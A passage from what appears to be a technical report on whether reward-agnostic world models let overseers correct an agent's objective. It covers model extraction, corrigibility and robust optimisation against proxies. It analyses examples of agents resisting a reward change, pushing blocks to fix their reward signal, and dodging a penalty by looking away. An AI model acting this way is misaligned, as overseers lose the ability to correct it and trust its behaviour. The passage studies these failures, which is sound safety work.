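The requirement of varied objectives is stronger than it may seem. Suppose the vase stands in the left corridor with probability $p$ and otherwise in the right one. Leaving either corridor pays 1, breaking the vase costs 2, and the owner may add a bonus $b$ for using the left corridor. Going left is better if

$$1 + b - 2p > 1 - 2(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad b > 4p - 2$$

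If the bonus is always 0, the robot only has to remember which corridor is more likely to contain the vase. It can forget whether $p$ was 0.8 or 0.9, because it goes right in both cases. A bonus of 1.4 makes that difference matter, since the robot should go left at 0.8 and right at 0.9. The robot has to remember $p$ exactly only if the possible bonuses cover the whole range from −2 to 2.

If the owner will only ever use the old reward, the vase affects no decision. By the same reasoning, a system that stores as little as possible must then discard information about the vase, which works against the overseer. The theorem therefore supports training on many objectives, but it guarantees nothing about an agent trained on only one, or about an objective outside the set the agent was prepared for.

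Real agents also fall short of the best possible decisions, and an agent with near-perfect average performance can still be useless for a particular correction. Suppose the correction is the vase penalty, one of 1,000 equally likely objectives. A robot that can't distinguish the corridors gets 0 on average under the penalty instead of 0.9, which lowers its average over all the objectives by only 0.0009.

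The assumption of minimal memory matters less to an overseer. Without it, the system might store its raw recordings instead of a compact model, but those would still contain the vase. Even under all four assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine how the memory encodes its beliefs, so the information may be in a form that the agent's planner can't use for a reward function it receives later.

### Recovering a model from an agent with the wrong reward

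If an agent has already trained on a reward its designers regret, they may be able to extract its knowledge and plan with it separately. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* extracts dynamics from an agent's action values, and its closing discussion suggests, as future work, using such models to audit agents and repurpose those trained on misspecified rewards. The experiments do not test either use.

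One experiment comes fairly close to a correction, though. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to reach positions in Mountain Car and extracted its model. They then used the model to plan a route to the top of the hill under a new speed limit of 0.05, although the fastest route requires a speed of at least 0.06. The model was accurate enough to plan for this goal, even though no training reward had depended on speed. But the values for the training goals did depend on speed, as they did on the arm's velocity in Reacher, and they might not depend on a vase.

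An analyst can extract the model even if the reward was misspecified, but needs to know which reward the agent trained on. However, a single reward may leave parts of the dynamics undetermined. An auditor could look for these parts by extracting the model several times from different initial guesses. Where the results disagree, the agent's values do not determine what its actions do, and a correction that depends on that part of the environment would need new data.

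### Why ability does not bring acceptance

So far this report has assumed that an engineer changes the reward and the agent cannot influence the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers agents that can influence it. The paper defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and argues that an agent built to maximise a fixed objective has an incentive not to cooperate.

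Suppose a robot expects to deliver ten more parcels under its present reward, but only six if its owner switches it to a reward that puts more weight on care. The robot compares these futures by its present reward, which counts parcels, so it prefers the future without the switch. A flexible model helps it predict more accurately what it would do under the new reward and what the owner will do next, but does not change this preference. Soares and colleagues examine one remedy, which compensates the agent so that it loses nothing by a correction. This removes its reason to resist, but gives it no reason to keep the correction mechanism working.

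An agent can interfere with its overseer's signal without any plan to resist. In a second arena, Rahtz and colleagues sent the reward through a pair of blocks whose distance apart encoded its value. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level and hid the rewards for apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It took its reward from the learned predictor instead of the blocks, and people had marked touching the blocks as bad. This protection relied on people recognising the interference, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

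### When the new reward is mistaken

An agent that can serve any reward will also serve a wrong one. Suppose the owner penalises the robot whenever its camera shows a broken vase. A robot with a poor model might turn right. One with an accurate model may find that it can turn left and avoid the penalty by looking away. A reward-agnostic model also doesn't restrict who supplies the reward, so it would work as well for an intruder's objective as for the owner's.

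Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study rewards that are only partly right. The agent has a proxy reward, whose correlation with the true one is $r$ in the situations that some familiar reference policy produces. Outside those situations the two can differ in any way. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

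$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

where $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Take a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and a policy that raises it to 1. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.46. If $\chi^2$ is 10, the guarantee is −0.41, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced, although it scores just as well on the proxy. A model that makes more behaviour available to the planner makes such departures easier to find.

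Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower bound. In five environments, these policies did better under the worst plausible reward than policies from an earlier method. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, their method also identifies the features a policy is most vulnerable to, and an overseer could check these before deployment.

This kind of caution can obstruct good corrections as well as bad ones. If the reference policy turns left or right at the junction with equal probability, a policy that always turns right has a $\chi^2$ of only 1 over the trip. If the reference policy has always turned left, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that sometimes turns right, and the bound cannot justify using one. The owner of a robot that has broken a vase on every trip would then have to trust the new penalty without the bound's support.
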